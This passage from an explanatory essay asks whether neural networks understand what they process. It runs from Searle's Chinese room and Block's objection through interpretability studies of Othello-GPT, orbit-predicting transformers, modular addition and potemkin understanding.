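Real networks are far too small to be Block's machine, but they might still rely on shallow tricks. Block suggests a hybrid combining a small store of conversations with tricks like those of ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father". A conversation may not reveal how much of a system's success comes from such tricks, so researchers also need evidence from inside the system.

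### Searle's room

The philosopher John Searle argued that running a program is never enough for understanding, which would mean that no discovery about a network's program could show that it understands. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagines being locked in a room with Chinese writing, which he can't read, and rules in English for matching Chinese symbols by their shapes. People pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he produces answers as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concludes that a computer running the same program wouldn't understand Chinese either, because it has nothing that he lacks. His argument applies to every program, whereas Block objected only to certain kinds of processing.

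The main reply is that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do everything in his head. The system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. He adds that the reply begs the question, since the only reason to think the system understands is that it gives the right answers. But in his own answer he assumes that nothing inside a person could understand Chinese unless the person did, which supporters of the reply deny.

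Looking inside networks can't settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether any computation is enough for understanding. Suppose researchers found that a network answers questions about stories by building a detailed model of the events. Searle could add those calculations to his rules and carry them out by hand, still without understanding the story. A supporter of the systems reply could take the same discovery as evidence that the network does understand it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes Searle's broader conclusion as the claim that minds must result from biological processes. Research on networks can still address Block's narrower concern, which is whether a system produces its answers in the wrong kind of way.

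### A board that the network never saw

The board game Othello provides some of the clearest evidence that a network can model things its training data doesn't directly show. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A legal move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who owns each square.

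*Emergent World Representations* (2022), by Kenneth Li and colleagues, describes Othello-GPT, the network in Chalmers's example. The researchers trained this transformer to continue lists of moves such as "E3, D3, C5", without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Its predicted moves were nearly always legal. Memorised games don't explain this, because the network still predicted legal moves in games that began with a particular opening move when the researchers left all such games, about a quarter of those possible, out of its training data.

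Using non-linear probes, the researchers could read the contents of each square with error rates as low as 1.7%. After they edited the network's representation of the board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even when those moves were illegal in the actual game.

Linear probes failed at first because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), by Neel Nanda and colleagues, showed that the network represents each disc as belonging either to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. The direction in the activations that represents a black disc on one turn therefore represents a white disc on the next. With the new labels, linear probes were almost perfect, and adding vectors to the activations was enough to change which moves the network predicted. In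 *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and found that the models learned similar features of the board.

Othello-GPT works out the board less elegantly. Beckmann and Queloz describe later findings that it uses many local rules in parallel. One rule updates particular squares only if a player has just moved at A4 and certain neighbouring squares are occupied. Other components detect patterns that make a move legal, or track how far the game has progressed and favour moves that are common at that stage. A person who had learned the game would apply the same rule for trapping discs everywhere on the board. The network seems to rely on many special cases, although researchers have not ruled out that it also has a more general procedure.

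These local rules are consistent with the evidence for a world model. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises earlier work as showing that the network first updates its model of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. Local rules can carry out both steps. So there is strong evidence that Othello-GPT represents the state of the game, but much weaker evidence that it has learned the rules in a general form. However, the network seems to rely less on its board model in the final moves of a game.

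### Predicting orbits without a law of gravity

Someone who understands a subject can usually apply that understanding to new tasks. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested networks for this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by fine-tuning them on a few examples of a new task and observing how they generalised.

Researchers gave each possible Othello board a random label of 0 or 1, trained networks on some of the labels, and tested them on other games. A network that generalised by board would give the same label to different move sequences that led to the same board, and would often give different labels to different boards. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer that had already learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer that had never been trained on Othello moves scored 0.71 and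 0.84.

Learning the game therefore did not make the transformer more likely to generalise by board. Networks trained on Othello tended to treat two boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. They may still have contained other information about the board, since two boards with the same legal moves now may allow different ones later, but this suggests that they did not readily use that information for a new task.

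Vafa and colleagues' best-known experiment concerns planets. Kepler discovered that planets move in ellipses, which made it possible to predict their positions accurately. Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems. It gives the force between a planet and its star as

*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂/*r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses and *r* is the distance between them.

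The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million sequences of positions from simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions in solar systems it had not seen. They then fine-tuned it to predict forces, but it did this badly in our own solar system, even after training on 1% of the true forces there.

Vafa and colleagues next fine-tuned the transformer on 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, and none resembled Newton's law. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The program found the correct law every time for a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities. They concluded that the transformer had learned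 piecemeal heuristics instead of a single law.

### Did the test erase the physics?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that fine-tuning destroyed the knowledge it was supposed to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the network's weights unchanged and trained a linear probe to read the force from its activations. On 50 test sets unlike the training data, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 for the network's own predictions after full fine-tuning. A linear probe on the raw positions reached only 0.45, so much of the force calculation took place in the network rather than in the probe.

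Fine-tuning had made speed and distance harder to read from the activations, but not mass. Internò and colleagues attribute this to the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it was before. In another experiment, networks failed to learn how supernova explosions develop, and a probe estimated their energy with an average error of 140%. Full fine-tuning reduced the error to 18%, because the networks learned the new task from the fine-tuning examples.

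The probe is good evidence that the orbit network contained information about force, though the probe's estimates were off by about 25% on average. But Internò and colleagues didn't test whether changing that information changed the predicted orbits, so the network may not have used it as a force law. Vafa and colleagues' result still counts against the network in one respect, because a physicist who practised on examples with a single type of star would not normally forget how gravity depends on distance.

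*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) blames the design of the original network. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens and had to learn that neighbouring tokens stood for nearby positions. It learned this only roughly, so the points of a circular orbit formed a fuzzy cloud in its internal map. This left the network without the accurate distances it needed to calculate gravity accurately.

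Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on exact coordinates and varied how many past positions they could use. With 100 positions, a linear probe could read the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly but could read the force less well. With only two positions, the force was almost perfectly readable and the ellipse was less so. The physics explains why two positions are enough. Over a short time Δ*t*,

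next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + *a*(Δ*t*)²,

where *a* is the acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms continue the planet's path in a straight line, and the last term bends it towards the star. A network that sees only two positions has to work out the bend, but one that sees 100 can fit an ellipse and follow it round.

These results also rest on probes. The formula nearly gives the acceleration from three successive positions, so the probe may partly reflect accurate predictions rather than a separate representation of force. Still, the contrast between the two networks suggests they solve the same task differently. The one that fitted ellipses made better long-range predictions, so training for accuracy would have favoured the method further from Newton's. Liu and colleagues suspect that the ellipse-fitting network would do worse in situations unlike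 its training. For example, a second star would pull a planet off its ellipse, but a network that calculated forces could in principle add the second star's force.

### Understanding in degrees

Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three levels of understanding, each of which depends on a different kind of internal organisation. They do not give a single verdict on whether language models understand.

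Conceptual understanding means connecting different appearances of the same thing. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that activated for the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they raised the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. State-of-the-world understanding means combining such concepts into facts and keeping track of changes, as Othello-GPT does with the board. Principled understanding means having a procedure that produces all of a collection of facts, in place of the collection itself.

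Their main example of principled understanding is a small transformer that learned addition modulo 113, where numbers restart at 0 after 112, much as hours do on a clock, so 55 + 71 gives 13 instead of 126. The network first memorised its training examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%.

Nanda and colleagues found that the network had learned to treat numbers as rotations of a circle. To add *a* and *b*, it combines their rotations and then gives each possible answer *c* a score based on

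cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113),

where *k* sets how far the circle turns for each number. The correct answer always scores 1. If *k* is 1, the answers on either side of it score 0.998, which is almost as high. If *k* is 40, they score −0.61, but some other wrong answers score nearly 1. The network adds the scores for five values of *k*, so only the correct answer scores highly on all of them.

This procedure covers every sum, including those missing from the training data, so it is much closer to a principle than the arithmetic heuristics in Llama 3 8B are. But the network can't use it to add modulo 114, whereas a person who understood the principle could. Beckmann and Queloz call understanding that is fixed during training "crystallized", in contrast to the "fluid" ability to discover a new principle while solving a problem.

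They also stress that a language model is a "motley mix" of mechanisms, many of them shallow, which work in parallel and sometimes compete. For example, researchers found a circuit that follows the logical form of an argument, but mechanisms that respond to the argument's content can outweigh it, making the model less likely to accept a valid argument with absurd premises. Finding a sophisticated mechanism is therefore not enough to show that a model understands a problem, because a simpler one may have determined its answer, just as a preference for safe play sometimes overrode look-ahead in the chess network.

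The graded view makes claims about understanding easier to test, because researchers can ask which mechanism produced an answer and how widely that mechanism applies. It doesn't resolve Searle's objection, since he would say that every level is only symbol manipulation. It also leaves open how much of a model's behaviour must come from the better mechanisms before we should say that the model as a whole understands a subject.

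### Correct definitions and wrong answers

People who can define a concept correctly can usually use it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), by Mancoridis and colleagues, tested whether the same is true of language models. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts and then to classify examples, produce their own and edit others. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then measured each model's "potemkin rate", which is how often it failed to use a concept it had defined correctly. For example, a model might correctly explain the syllable pattern of a haiku but then accept a poem that breaks it. The rates were high for every model and in every subject area.

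Beckmann and Queloz's account might explain these failures if a model uses one mechanism to recall a definition that appeared many times in its training data and another to judge examples. But this study tested only behaviour, so it can't confirm that explanation. A model might also understand a concept but fail for another reason, such as difficulty counting syllables. The study tested models available by mid-2025, including GPT-4o, so its failure rates may not apply to the models of late 2026. Even so, it suggests that a question that reliably reveals understanding in people may not do so in a model, because a model can go wrong in ways that people rarely do.

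### What does proving a conjecture show?

By late 2026, AI systems were proving conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. A system can't have retrieved such a proof from its training data, because nobody had written one. The proof as a whole is therefore not a stored answer like those in Block's machine, though people may have thought of many of its parts.

A system also can't find a long proof just by producing steps that look like the ones mathematicians usually write. If a proof has 500 steps, and 1,000 steps look plausible at each point, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible sequences, the same as the number of strings in the objection to Block's machine. A program that checks proofs can reject invalid steps, but many valid steps don't help prove the theorem. To finish in a reasonable time, the system has to be good at choosing steps that help, or at abandoning an approach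 that isn't working.

A successful proof doesn't show how the system makes those choices. The system may write out long chains of reasoning, make thousands of attempts and use a proof checker, in which case the proof is the achievement of the whole system and not of any single forward pass. The network at its centre might represent why a method works, or it might have a very large number of heuristics about which methods suit which problems. Beckmann and Queloz argue that even broad success isn't enough to tell whether a system relies on a few unifying principles or on many heuristics.

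Success in mathematics is nevertheless better evidence of understanding than success at predicting orbits. The orbit networks could do well by continuing a familiar kind of curve, but a system that proves an open conjecture has to combine ideas in a way nobody has before, and a single wrong step can invalidate the proof. Heuristics that can do this reliably must capture many of the connections between mathematical ideas. If understanding means grasping such connections, then understanding mathematics differs from having enough good heuristics only in how general and unified those heuristics are.

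Researchers could test this by removing one of the theorem's assumptions and asking the system which step fails, or by giving it a problem from another field that the same idea would solve. They could also look for an internal representation of the assumption while the system is writing the proof, and change it to represent a weaker assumption. If the network uses the assumption as a mathematician would, it should stop taking the steps that need the original assumption and keep the others.
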